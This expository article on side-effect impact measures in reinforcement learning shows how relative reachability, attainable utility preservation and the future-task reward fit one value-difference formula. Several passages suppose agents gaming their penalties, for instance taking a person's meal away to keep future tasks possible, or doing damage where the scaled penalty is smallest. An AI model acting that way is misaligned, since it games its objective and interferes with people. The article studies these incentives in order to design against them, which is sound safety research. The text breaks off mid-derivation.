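# Value-difference impact measures: one formula behind relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and future-task rewards

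## Side effects and how a penalty for them enters an agent's reward

A side effect is a change that an artificial agent makes to its environment but that its task did not require. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. To discourage side effects, designers can use an impact measure, a rule that assigns a number to how far the agent has changed its surroundings. They subtract that number from the agent's task reward so that it learns to prefer less disruptive ways of doing the task. Much of the vocabulary for impact measures dates from papers published between 2016 and 2020, several of which tested the idea in gridworlds, toy environments about the size of a board game. Two of the best-known measures, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, are instances of one general formula. Understanding it requires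 a few terms from the standard model of a decision-making agent.

### The agent and its world

That model is the Markov decision process. For example, a robot in a room 16 squares long and 5 wide starts at one end of the middle row and has to get to the other end. A vase stands on one of the squares in between.

The *state* is a full description of the situation at one time step. Here it consists of the robot's square and whether the vase is whole or broken, so there are at most 160 states. The *actions* are the agent's possible moves: up, down, left and right. *Transitions* are the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another. In the example grid of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the command "right" moves the robot right with probability 0.8, up with probability 0.1 and down with probability 0.1. In a deterministic world it would always move the robot right. The *reward*,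 r(s, a), is the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s, such as 1 for the step that reaches the far end and 0 for every other step.

The "Markov" in the name means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The state therefore has to include whatever part of the past still matters. For example, if the robot broke the vase ten steps ago, the current state includes a broken vase.

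Future reward counts for less than present reward. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works through the case γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. The two routes in the room have these same lengths, 15 steps straight through the vase and 17 around it.

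A *policy* assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to every state. "Go right, unless the vase stands on the next square, in which case go up" is part of one. The *value function* V gives, for each state, the discounted reward the agent can expect from there on. Textbooks define one value function per policy, but in work on impact measures V usually means the best of them, the value the agent could obtain by acting as well as possible. This maximum is well defined because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, a single policy attains it in every state of a finite process with discounting. In the deterministic version of the room, V at the starting square is 0.86.

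The *action-value function* Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward. From the starting square, Q is 0.86 for a step right and 0.84 for a step up, which requires a step down later.

The robot's last action is the *no-op*, which means doing nothing for one time step. The robot stands still while the clock on the wall keeps ticking. Here it would waste a step, so its Q is 0.99¹⁶, or 0.85. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) assumes a no-op that has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. Programmers build such an action into gridworlds, but Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, conceded in an interview on the podcast AXRP that "doing nothing" has no such clear meaning in the real world.

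### A vase on the path, and eggs for an omelette

The state includes the vase, but the reward does not depend on it. The best policy therefore goes straight through the vase, for a gain of less than 0.02. (Without discounting or a penalty per step, both routes would be worth 1, and the robot would have no reason to prefer either.) *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes the general case using a robot that knocks over a vase of water while moving a box across a room. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the others, so an agent that optimizes it may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage at its task.

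Side effects are hard to avoid by writing rewards more carefully, because designers are usually advised not to reward how an agent reaches its goal. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* recommends that the reward convey only what the designer wants achieved. A chess program should earn reward for winning and none for capturing pieces, since otherwise it might learn to capture pieces and lose. The advice is sound for chess, where nothing on the board matters once the game is over. In a furnished room, however, an agent may break a vase on the way to its goal, and a reward that covers only the goal doesn't penalize the damage.

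A negative reward for breaking the vase works for one vase. But Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can be sure of having thought of everything. Krakovna and colleagues grant that explicit lists of penalties can be enough for an agent that works in a narrow set of environments, but they doubt that such lists will keep up as environments grow more complex, given the human input they require. Leike, Martic and colleagues had already called the explicit approach labor-intensive and brittle in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of small test environments, and asked for a general heuristic instead.

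A general penalty could also be reused across agents. Amodei and colleagues observe that a painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs but should both avoid knocking over furniture, so a penalty that works for one may well work for the other. A general penalty also helps with side effects the designer can't foresee. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) split the ideal reward into a part about the task and a part about how to behave in the environment whatever the task. The designer can anticipate most of what matters for the task, but the environmental part would have to cover everything else that could go wrong. A penalty on large changes is a rough substitute for that part. This assumes that people have already arranged their surroundings more or less to their liking, as in a tidy office but not a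 burning one, so that an arbitrary change is more likely to do harm than good.

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) add that a reward may be corrected too late. Designers can rewrite a factory robot's reward after seeing it misbehave, but this won't repair an expensive machine the robot has already wrecked. Turner and colleagues consider mistakes in the reward inevitable and want the agent to leave the world in a condition where fixing them still helps.

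A side-effect penalty must discourage irreversible changes that the task doesn't require while still allowing those it does. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with two cases. In the first, the agent has to get from point A to point B as quickly as possible, and a vase that will break on contact stands in the shortest path. In the second, the agent has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. An agent guided only by its task reward does something irreversible in both cases, but it could avoid breaking the vase by taking a little longer, whereas it can't make the omelette without breaking eggs.

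Much of the earlier work on safe exploration, which tries to keep an agent from doing damage while it learns, used hard constraints that let the agent do anything except cross a certain line. Constraints work well when the designer knows exactly where the line is, but they are too rigid as a general rule against side effects. Krakovna and colleagues consider the constraint that the agent must never make its starting state unreachable. This prevents the agent from breaking a vase, but it also prevents it from breaking eggs for an omelette, however large the reward, because both actions are irreversible.

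### The total reward and the parameter β

Their alternative is to put a price on change. At each time step t the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

The first term is the ordinary task reward. In the second, sₜ₊₁ is the actual state after the action, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the *baseline state*, which the designer chooses for comparison (the simplest choice is the agent's starting state). The *deviation measure* d gives a number for how far the actual state is from the baseline state. The *scaling parameter* β, zero or larger, converts that number into units of reward. Turner and colleagues write it as λ, as do Lindner and colleagues.

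Some made-up numbers show how this separates the vase from the eggs. Suppose that breaking either one adds up, over the whole episode and after discounting, to a deviation of 1, that merely walking about adds nothing, and that a finished omelette brings a reward of 1 after 15 steps, just as arrival at point B does on the short route. The agent then compares these totals:

| β | Through the vase | Around the vase | Omelette | No omelette |
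|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.14 | 0.84 | −0.14 | 0 |

At β = 0.01, the penalty is too weak to make the detour worthwhile, so the agent breaks the vase. At β = 1, it leaves the vase intact but will not break an egg either. Between about 0.02 and 0.86, it does the right thing in both cases, with no instruction about vases or eggs. The outcome in each case depends on how much task reward the agent would forgo by leaving the object intact.

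Whether a side effect counts as unnecessary therefore becomes a matter of degree. If the only way around the vase took 200 extra steps, the robot would get a reward of 0.12 for taking the detour. At β = 0.5 it would break the vase instead, even though it could complete the task without doing so. Whether that is a defect depends on how valuable the vase is.

Penalties and constraints are closely related. Lindner and colleagues point out that β can be read as a Lagrange multiplier, because for a suitable β, maximizing the penalized reward has the same solution as maximizing the task reward under a cap on deviation. Amodei and colleagues had also considered giving the agent a limited budget of impact. But the right cap differs from task to task. With the numbers above, a cap of 0 rules out the omelette and a cap of 1 lets the robot break the vase, so somebody would have to set the cap for each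 task, whereas one β worked for both tasks.

In practice a designer has to find a suitable β, and experiments give some idea of how wide the workable range is. Turner and colleagues tested a penalty of this form in gridworlds where reaching the goal earned a reward of 1. In a room with a crate that the agent could push irretrievably into a corner, the side effect began to appear as they made β small. They also found a sharp upper limit. They had normalized the penalty so that it was exactly β for ending the episode, which left 1 − β for reaching the goal, and with β above 1 the agent never ended the episode by reaching the goal. Based on these results, they suggested that a designer could start with a high β and lower it until the agent becomes useful, so that any error is on the side of caution.

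Lindner and colleagues doubt this, because lowering β in fixed steps can jump straight from a value at which the agent does nothing to one at which it does damage. They cite an earlier warning by Armstrong and Levinstein that the useful range may be very narrow and hard to find safely. The made-up example had a comfortable range only because d was similar for the eggs and the vase. If d had been more than about fifty times as high for the eggs, no β would have worked for both. The room for error therefore depends on d, and a designer cannot determine it from β.

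For each penalty in each environment, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300, against a task reward of 50 in most of their gridworlds. They kept the weight with the best average performance over the last 100 of 10,000 training episodes. This performance score, which the agent couldn't see, measured what the designers wanted, including avoiding side effects. The search is a fair way to compare penalties, because each is judged at the best of its eight weights, but it isn't a way to choose a weight for deployment, because designers can only score side effects they have already thought of.

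The same trade-off appears in language-model agents. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents that do favors for one team that may harm another, absent team. A penalty on harmful favors cut the rate of harm among what the paper calls trap favors from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the share of favors granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the requesters' success fell by the same amount. The experimenters had named the penalized harm in advance, so the result is evidence about how a penalty affects helpfulness, but it leaves open whether a general impact measure would have penalized that harm without their specifying it.

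Tuning β cannot fix some failures. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and earns reward for output, with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases compared with an idle plant. Some of the possible reactions give off oxygen and others something toxic. If the toxic reaction produces less waste by weight, the penalty favors it. With a high β, the system shuts the plant down. With a lower one, it runs the plant but may use the toxic reaction. No value in between helps, because β multiplies the whole of d and cannot change which of two outcomes has the larger d.

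## The general formula, with relative reachability and attainable utility preservation as instances

Designing an impact measure therefore mostly means choosing what goes into d. In 2018 there were two detailed proposals. Krakovna's group had introduced *relative reachability*, which penalizes an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. Alexander Turner, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, built on it with *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue each of a set of goals. The two penalties differed in several ways, so if an agent behaved well under one and badly under the other, it was hard to tell which difference was responsible.

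Commenting on Turner's proposal, Krakovna listed four design choices that she considered independent: the baseline, the core quantity to compare between the baseline and the current state, the function to apply to that quantity (its absolute value, or reductions only), and the scaling of the result. Relative reachability and AUP each used one combination of these choices, and a designer could equally well use others. She said that the combinations needed testing and that she hoped to do it herself. Krakovna and colleagues tested them in the 2019 revision of their paper, which also turned most of the list into a formula. Turner and colleagues also separated the baseline from the rest of the penalty, and they tested variants of AUP that each differed from the original in one choice.

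### Three baselines

Suppose a robot shoves a crate across the floor at its third step and moves one square to the left at its tenth, while a clock on the wall ticks once per step. After the tenth step, a designer could compare the actual state with any of these:

| Baseline | How to obtain the state | Clock | Crate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Keep the state in which the agent was switched on | 0 ticks | Original place |
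| Inaction | Run ten no-ops from the start | 10 ticks | Original place |
| Stepwise inaction | Run the robot's own first nine actions, then one no-op | 10 ticks | New place |

With the starting-state baseline, the comparison includes the movement of the clock, which the robot never touched. With the inaction baseline, it includes the crate at this step and every later one. With the stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, the crate counted at step three, and only the move to the left counts at step ten.

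Turner and colleagues interpret each baseline as an assumption about how the world becomes useful. The starting-state baseline suits a world that was already well arranged when the agent arrived. The inaction baseline suits a world that will become well arranged through processes already under way if the agent doesn't interfere. The stepwise baseline suits a world that keeps changing in response to the agent, for example because people react to what the agent does.

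The names of these baselines vary between papers. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) calls the inaction baseline "initial mode" and the stepwise baseline "stepwise mode". *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, uses "future inaction baseline" for a world in which the agent stops acting from the present step on. One step ahead, this is the same as the stepwise baseline.

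The "do nothing" baseline can also be defined in more than one way. Krakovna's group has the agent take the no-op at every step. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) had instead compared the actual world with one in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the AI on. Lindner and colleagues point out that the two baselines differ slightly, because an agent's presence can influence its environment. For example, office staff who know that a cleaning robot is running may leave their crumbs for it, even if it never moves.

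### The formula and its parts

Given a baseline state s′ and the actual state s, Krakovna and colleagues write the deviation as

d(s; s′) = Σₓ wₓ · f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s))

The index x runs over a set of goals, which the paper calls sources of value. These goals serve only to measure the agent's impact. Vₓ(s) is the value of state s if the agent pursued goal x instead of its task. The difference Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s) is positive if goal x is harder to achieve from the actual state s than from the baseline state s′, and negative if it is easier.

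The *summary function* f turns each difference into a contribution to the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues consider a *decrease-only* function, max(difference, 0), which counts only losses, and an *absolute* function, |difference|, which counts both losses and gains. The weight wₓ sets how much goal x matters in the sum.

Krakovna and colleagues call any d of this form a *value-difference measure*. They use *deviation measure* for everything apart from the baseline, which includes the designer's choice of goals, summary function f and weights. They stress that f can be chosen independently of the goals and weights. Relative reachability normally uses the decrease-only function and AUP the absolute one, but either function works with either set of goals.

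In a small example, a cup is about to roll off a table. A robot catches it but knocks over a lamp, which breaks. The designer uses the inaction baseline, which compares the result with a room where the lamp still works and the cup is broken. Each of three goals gives a reward of 1 on completion. With a discount factor of 0.9, a goal that takes N steps is worth 0.9ᴺ, and a goal the robot can never achieve is worth 0.

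| Goal | Steps from baseline | Value from baseline | Steps from actual state | Value from actual state | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the door | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Switch on the lamp | 2 | 0.81 | never | 0 | 0.81 |
| Fill the cup | never | 0 | 3 | 0.729 | −0.729 |

Let each goal have weight 1/3. The decrease-only measure is (0 + 0.81 + 0)/3 = 0.27, all of it due to the lamp. The absolute measure is (0 + 0.81 + 0.729)/3 = 0.513. Saving the cup adds 0.243, so this measure penalizes the robot nearly as much for that as for breaking the lamp.

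Without a summary function, the gain would cancel most of the loss and d would be only 0.027. A robot could then make up for a broken lamp by rescuing a cup. Krakovna and colleagues raise a similar objection to a penalty based on *empowerment*, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future. If an agent replaced a dish of sushi with a vase, it might have as much control as before, and the penalty would miss the destroyed sushi. A value-difference measure avoids this by applying f to each goal separately before adding up the results.

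The weights can make some losses count more than others. If switching on the lamp had a weight of 1/2 and the other goals 1/4 each, the decrease-only measure would rise from 0.27 to 0.405. But Lindner and colleagues note that to tell good changes from bad ones, the designer would need value functions that reflect what people care about across all possible states, and mistakes in specifying those are as likely as mistakes in the original reward. Much of the appeal of an impact measure is that it should work with goals nobody has chosen carefully.

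### Relative reachability

Relative reachability uses one goal for every state of the environment, namely to get to that state. The value function for such a goal is the *reachability* of state y from state x:

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᵣᴺ]

Here N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and γᵣ is a discount factor that may differ from the one for the task. A state is fully reachable from itself, so R(y; y) = 1. For any other state x, each action gives an average reachability of y over the states it may lead to, and R(x; y) is γᵣ times the largest of these averages. In a deterministic world, R(x; y) is γᵣ raised to the length of the shortest path from x to y, or 0 if there is no path.

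If γᵣ = 1, the length of the path makes no difference. Krakovna and colleagues show that R(x; y) is then the agent's maximum probability of ever getting from x to y.

Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over the set S of all states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ_y max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

In terms of the general formula, the goals are the |S| states, each with weight 1/|S|, and f is decrease-only. The measure lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0 if every state is at least as reachable from the current state as from the baseline.

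The room with the vase from the earlier example has 80 squares, which gives 80 states with a broken vase and 79 with a whole one, since the robot can't stand on the vase's square without breaking it. Let γᵣ = 1. From a baseline with a whole vase, all 159 states are reachable. Breaking the vase makes the 79 states with a whole vase permanently unreachable, so d = 79/159, or about 0.5. Walking around the vase gives d = 0, because the robot can always walk back.

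With γᵣ below 1, the agent is also penalized for changes it could reverse, including ordinary movement. Suppose a robot stands in the middle of a corridor of five squares and takes a step to the right, while in the baseline it stays where it is. Three squares are now one step farther away and two are one step nearer. The average loss is 0.054 at γᵣ = 0.9 and 0.006 at 0.99, the value that Krakovna and colleagues used for their discounted measures.

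Equal weights make the result depend on how finely the designer describes the world. Suppose the state also recorded where the shards of the vase lay, in nine possible arrangements, and the robot could kick them from any arrangement into any other. There would then be 720 states with a broken vase instead of 80. Breaking the vase would still make 79 states unreachable, but the total would now be 799, so d would fall from about 0.5 to about 0.1 for the same broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight, since people value some states much more than others, and learning the weights from human feedback. That might correct for the effect of how the world is described, but it would require some of the human input that a general penalty was meant to avoid.

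The exact measure also requires computing how reachable each state is from every other. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, the agent began by treating all distinct states as unreachable from one another. After each move, it updated the shortest known path between every pair of states that the new link connected. This procedure assumes a deterministic world. Even the vase room has 159² = 25,281 ordered pairs of states, and Krakovna and colleagues concede that the computation is not feasible for environments much more complex than gridworlds. They propose using a set of representative states instead.

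### Attainable utility preservation

AUP replaces the goals of reaching particular states with a list of *auxiliary reward functions* R₁, R₂, and so on, which can be anything. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds the list had 30 entries by default, generated by assigning a random reward between 0 and 1 to every state. Their definition of the penalty compares two actions instead of two states:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

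Qᵢ(s, a) is the action-value function for the auxiliary reward Rᵢ. The penalty adds up how much the value for each auxiliary reward rises or falls when the agent acts instead of waiting.

No baseline state appears in this definition, but there is one hidden in it. Suppose first that each auxiliary reward depends only on the state. The agent then collects Rᵢ(s) in the current state whatever it does next, and the rest of its value comes from the following state:

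Qᵢ(s, a) = Rᵢ(s) + γ · E[Vᵢ(state after a)]

Qᵢ(s, no-op) = Rᵢ(s) + γ · E[Vᵢ(state after no-op)]

Subtracting the second line from the first removes Rᵢ(s), which leaves

PENALTY(s, a) = γ · Σᵢ |E[Vᵢ(state after a)] − E[Vᵢ(state after no-op)]|

In a deterministic world, each action leads to only one state, so the averages E drop out. The state after the no-op is the stepwise inaction baseline. AUP's penalty is then a value-difference measure with the absolute summary function and a weight of γ on every goal.

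With random transitions, the two forms can give different penalties, because AUP averages over chance before it takes the absolute value. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a door is locked at the next step, whatever the agent does, and an auxiliary goal is worth 1 with the door open and 0 with it locked. The average value is 0.5 after any action and after the no-op, so AUP's penalty is 0. If a designer instead simulated one state for the action and, independently, one for the no-op, and put both into the general formula, the two tosses would differ half the time and the absolute measure would average 0.5. Even an agent that did nothing would receive this average penalty. Naiff and Goel therefore treat the baseline state as a random variable wherever transitions are random, and note that the baseline Q-values in AUP are not random, since each is already an average.

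If an auxiliary reward depends on the action, the penalty includes another term, because the Rᵢ(s, a) in Qᵢ(s, a) no longer cancels against Rᵢ(s, no-op). For example, suppose an auxiliary reward function gives a reward of 1 for pressing a disconnected button. Pressing it leaves the world as it was, but the penalty for that goal is 1. Turner and colleagues' definition allows such rewards, although the random ones in their experiments depended only on the state. To fit action-dependent rewards into the general formula, a designer can count the last action as part of the state, a device that Lindner and colleagues mention.

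The agent can learn the Qᵢ by trial and error while it learns its task. After each step, it updates one table for each auxiliary reward function and one for the penalized task reward. With the 30 auxiliary functions, that makes 31 tables, while relative reachability uses a table of all pairs of states. Turner and colleagues prove that both the penalized reward and its Q-function converge.

### Why AUP's weights are not constants

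The size of the penalty so far depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards, which are arbitrary. A designer who multiplied all of them by ten would get a penalty ten times as large. Turner and colleagues therefore divide by a second quantity before applying β:

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

SCALE(s) is the total auxiliary value the agent could attain if it waited one step. Dividing by it works only if the auxiliary rewards are positive. The designer can instead divide by the penalty of some mild action. Dividing by SCALE(s) gives each auxiliary goal a weight of γ/SCALE(s) in the general formula, which changes from state to state.

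Suppose that in one state, two auxiliary goals are each worth 0.9 if the agent waits. An action that lowers both by 0.09 has a PENALTY of 0.18 and a SCALE of 1.8, so the scaled penalty is 0.1. In another state, where each goal is worth only 0.1 if the agent waits, the same drops give a scaled penalty of 0.18/0.2 = 0.9. The scaled penalty expresses the change as a share of what the agent could have attained after waiting.

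This is why the penalty for ending the episode is exactly β. The agent can attain nothing afterward, so every Qᵢ for that action is 0 and PENALTY equals SCALE. The penalty for losing attainable value can therefore never exceed β, but the penalty for gaining it has no such limit. If an action raised both goals from 0.1 to 0.9, PENALTY/SCALE would be 1.6/0.2 = 8. An agent that can initially do little would therefore be penalized heavily for becoming much more capable.

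Dividing by SCALE removes the common unit but not every arbitrary feature of the rewards. If the designer multiplies only one auxiliary reward function by ten, that goal will dominate both sums. If the designer adds 1 to every auxiliary reward in a task without an end, the optimal policies and PENALTY stay the same. But SCALE grows by 1/(1 − γ) for each goal, or 250 at Turner and colleagues' default discount factor of 0.996, so the scaled penalty shrinks. Turner and colleagues claim only that the scaled penalty is roughly independent of the size of the auxiliary values.

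Restatements of AUP differ in how they weight the auxiliary goals. Krakovna and colleagues and Lindner and colleagues both give each goal a constant weight of one over the number of goals. The resulting penalty fits the general formula, but it isn't the one that Turner and colleagues tested. Naiff and Goel come closer with a weight of 1/ΣQ(r, no-op), where r runs over the auxiliary reward functions, but their notation leaves out the state, so the weight looks like a constant. To include AUP as tested, the general formula has to allow weights that depend on the agent's current state.

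The difference affects the total penalty over an episode. With constant weights, a given loss of value adds the same penalty wherever it occurs. With AUP's weights, it adds less where the agent's prospects are good, so an agent might lower its total penalty by doing its damage there. AUP also penalizes gains, so the agent would incur a penalty for improving its prospects. Whether that penalty outweighs the reduction depends on the environment.

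### When AUP becomes relative reachability

Turner and colleagues describe relative reachability as a special case of AUP. Krakovna and colleagues agree, provided that there is one auxiliary reward function per state, which equals 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else, and that the agent can't return to the state in the same episode. An agent that pursues such a reward receives 1 after N steps and nothing afterward, so the value is the expected value of γᴺ, which is the definition of reachability.

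The second condition is necessary because an agent could otherwise stay in the rewarded state and collect 1 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.996, a rewarded state where the agent can stay forever has a value of 250, but its reachability from itself is 1. Turner and colleagues dealt with this in their experiments by capping the Q-values at 1. The cap brings the values back into the same range as reachability but can lose information about distance. If the agent can stay in the rewarded state indefinitely, the uncapped value is about 240 from ten steps away and 231 from twenty, but the capped value is 1 from both distances.

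Even if both conditions hold, only the value functions coincide. AUP still counts gains as well as losses, divides by SCALE and compares with the stepwise baseline. Relative reachability, as Turner and colleagues tested it, counted only losses and used the inaction baseline. So "special case" is accurate for the goals, but converting one complete penalty into the other also requires changing f, the weights and the baseline.

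The shared formula helped show which of these differences mattered. AUP passed all five of Turner and colleagues' gridworld tests, and relative reachability failed two. AUP with relative reachability's baseline failed one of those two, and AUP with the decrease-only function failed the other. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner concludes that relative reachability would pass all five tests with the stepwise baseline and the absolute function. He infers this from the variants' results and doesn't report running that combination. Krakovna and colleagues did run it in three gridworlds of their own, and it performed about as well as attainable utility with the same settings. This evidence suggests that AUP's richer set of goals contributed little to its better results.

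AUP's goals may still have a practical advantage, because a designer can use just a few of them. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, five random auxiliary reward functions were enough. They took this as a sign that the values of different goals tend to rise and fall together, so protecting a few arbitrary goals also protects others. The gridworlds were tiny, though, and five may not be enough in a larger environment such as a warehouse. Turner speculates that a small set of goals related to the task would work better in more realistic settings. A factory robot that had already learned to handle vases, clean and make widgets could keep those three Q-functions as its auxiliary set for a more ambitious job. It would then be penalized for breaking vases, making a mess or damaging the equipment, even though nobody had listed those side effects.

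### Measures that compare the worlds themselves

Like value-difference measures, Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal subtracts a multiple of a penalty from a goal. Its penalty compares how the world turns out, whereas a value-difference measure compares what an agent could achieve from a given state of the world.

They imagine that the AI turns on only if a signal gets through a wire, which runs through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it. This gives a precise meaning to the world in which the AI never ran. They then choose a huge number of variables, perhaps billions, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds count as the same if they agree on all of these. The penalty is the largest difference, over all combinations of values w, between the probability of that combination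 with the AI on and with it off:

R = max over w of |P(w | AI on) − P(w | AI off)|

If the most affected combination had a probability of 0.25 with the AI off and 0.20 with it on, the penalty R (which does not stand for reachability) would be 0.05. The hope is that an AI couldn't gain much power without disturbing some of the variables.

Comparing probabilities avoids large penalties for accidental effects. Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The apricots in the breakfast lead the voter to pick Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The consequences are large, but nobody could have predicted them from the choice of breakfast, so the probability of each result is about the same with or without the AI, and the penalty is small. If the designer instead compared a single actual course of events with a single baseline,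 the penalty would include the full effect of the changed election result. Lindner and colleagues recommended comparing probabilities for this reason in 2021, when they knew of no impact measure that had put the idea into practice.

Naiff and Goel restate the proposal in a way that shows how close it is to the value-difference family. They represent each state by a long list of features and measure the distance between the actual list and the baseline list, for instance by the largest single difference. AUP does much the same with a list of attainable values, but adds up the differences. Unlike the original proposal, the restatement compares the features of particular states, so it would count an unpredictable election as impact.

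A list of physical features also needs some notion of relevance. Naiff and Goel describe an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth, so that the planets' orbits have shifted noticeably a billion years later. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. Value-difference measures count physical changes only through their effect on what the agent can achieve, but the designer still has to decide what is relevant when choosing the goals.

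Armstrong and Levinstein have a second version of their measure that looks more like AUP. It takes a large set of utility functions, which score outcomes by different standards, and finds the largest difference that the AI being on makes to any function's expected score, given various sets of other facts. Because it uses expected scores, this measure depends on what will probably happen, whereas AUP depends on what the agent could bring about if it tried. Suppose an AI acquires a master key to an office building and leaves it in a drawer. As long as it never uses the key, the expected scores hardly change, unless one of the utility functions is about the key itself. But AUP penalizes the agent as soon as it acquires the key, because every auxiliary goal that lies behind a locked door has become easier to attain.

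## The future-task reward as an instance of the same formula

Krakovna said in a 2021 AXRP interview that relative reachability had been somewhat ad hoc. It seemed a natural way to measure impact, but she hadn't derived it from anything more basic. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues began by asking why people mind side effects. They answered that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. If a robot breaks a vase while crossing a room, it can't later put flowers in that vase for a dinner party. If nobody were ever going to use the room again, the broken vase wouldn't matter.

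To define side effects, a designer then only has to specify which tasks might come next, which Krakovna and colleagues consider the simpler problem. The reward they derived from this idea is nearly the same as relative reachability in deterministic environments.

### A reward for being ready for the next task

The paper simplifies the future to a single further task. The agent doesn't know what it will be, and it will have to start from whatever state the current task leaves behind. While it works on the current task, the agent receives an auxiliary reward in addition to its task reward:

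r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that the next task is task i. Each possible task is to reach one particular state, with a reward of 1 on arrival, and F gives every task the same probability, 1/|S|. Vᵢ(s), the value of s for task i, is therefore the reachability of that task's goal state, E[γᴺ], and the sum is the average reachability of all states from s. The designer adds this reward to the task reward, but subtracts the penalties in the previous section.

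The factor D(s) is 1 if the current task ends in state s and 1 − γ otherwise. Krakovna and colleagues interpret the discount factor γ as the probability that the current task continues for another step. At γ = 0.99, there is a 1% chance at each step that the current task stops and the next one begins, so the agent's readiness for the next task gets 1% of its full weight at each step until the current task ends. The discounted weights add up to 1, however long the task takes.

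If F puts all its probability on the starting state, this reward reduces to the older idea of rewarding the agent only for being able to return to where it began. With the uniform F, returning to the start is one of many possible tasks.

Krakovna and colleagues argue that tasks of reaching a single state can stand in for more complex tasks, which often break down into simple ones. For example, a robot that has left two vases intact can also do a task that needs both. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper objected that a robot in a museum would need a separate future task for every statue. But the uniform F already includes every state in which a given statue is whole. If that is half of all states, the chance that the statue is not whole in any of ten randomly drawn goal states is 1 in 1,024.

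### The reference agent

In this basic form, the reward also gives the agent a reason to stop other people from using things up. If a human is about to eat a meal, every future task that involves the meal is about to become impossible, and the agent can prevent this by taking the food away. This is an example of *interference*, which means acting to stop events that the agent did not cause in order to improve its score. To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent with an imaginary *reference agent*. After T steps of the current task, the algorithm works as follows:

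1. Follow a baseline policy, such as taking only no-ops, from the starting state for T steps. The result is the baseline state s′.
2. Draw a possible next task i from F.
3. Simulate two agents that both head for the goal of task i as fast as they can. One starts from the actual state s, and the reference agent starts from s′.
4. If one of them arrives first, let it wait for the other. When both have arrived, record γ raised to the number of steps this took.
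5. Repeat with other tasks, average the results and multiply by β · D(s).

If the agent needs N steps and the reference agent needs N′, the later arrival comes after max(N, N′) steps. The value of task i is therefore

Vᵢ(s, s′) = E[γ^max(N, N′)]

The agent loses reward if it is farther from the goal than the reference agent, but gains nothing by being closer. If the reference agent can never reach the goal, the value is 0 whatever the agent has done, so tasks that would have become impossible anyway add nothing to the reward. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a world without randomness, an agent with no other reward can't do better than follow the baseline policy.

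The agent learns the values of the future tasks while it explores, using a sample of ten tasks at a time. It learns the effects of doing nothing from the times it has taken the no-op, and assumes that nothing changes in states where it hasn't taken the no-op. An exact version stores the values in a table, but this took up too much memory in the largest test puzzle, which had three boxes and three coins. A small neural network can instead estimate the value for any state and goal. One half of the network turns the state into five numbers, the other half does the same for the goal, and the estimate depends on how well the two sets match.

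Krakovna and colleagues also changed how they chose β. For relative reachability, they had chosen the β that performed best on a score that included side effects. For the exact version of the future-task reward, they tested eight values from 0.3 to 1000 and chose the highest at which the agent still received its full task reward. A designer can apply this rule without having thought of any particular side effect. The rule also addresses a concern from the reviews that an agent might never cook eggs because a later task might need them. If the agent's task is to make an omelette, a β that prevents it from doing so is too high. However, the rule strongly favors caution, since an agent with the highest workable β may take a very long detour to avoid breaking a cheap vase.

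### From the smaller value to relative reachability

Without randomness, N and N′ are fixed numbers. Because γ is less than 1, more steps mean a smaller value, so the later arrival corresponds to the smaller of the two values V = γᴺ and V′ = γᴺ′:

γ^max(N, N′) = min(V, V′)

The smaller of the two is V′ minus whatever amount V falls short of it:

min(V, V′) = V′ − max(V′ − V, 0)

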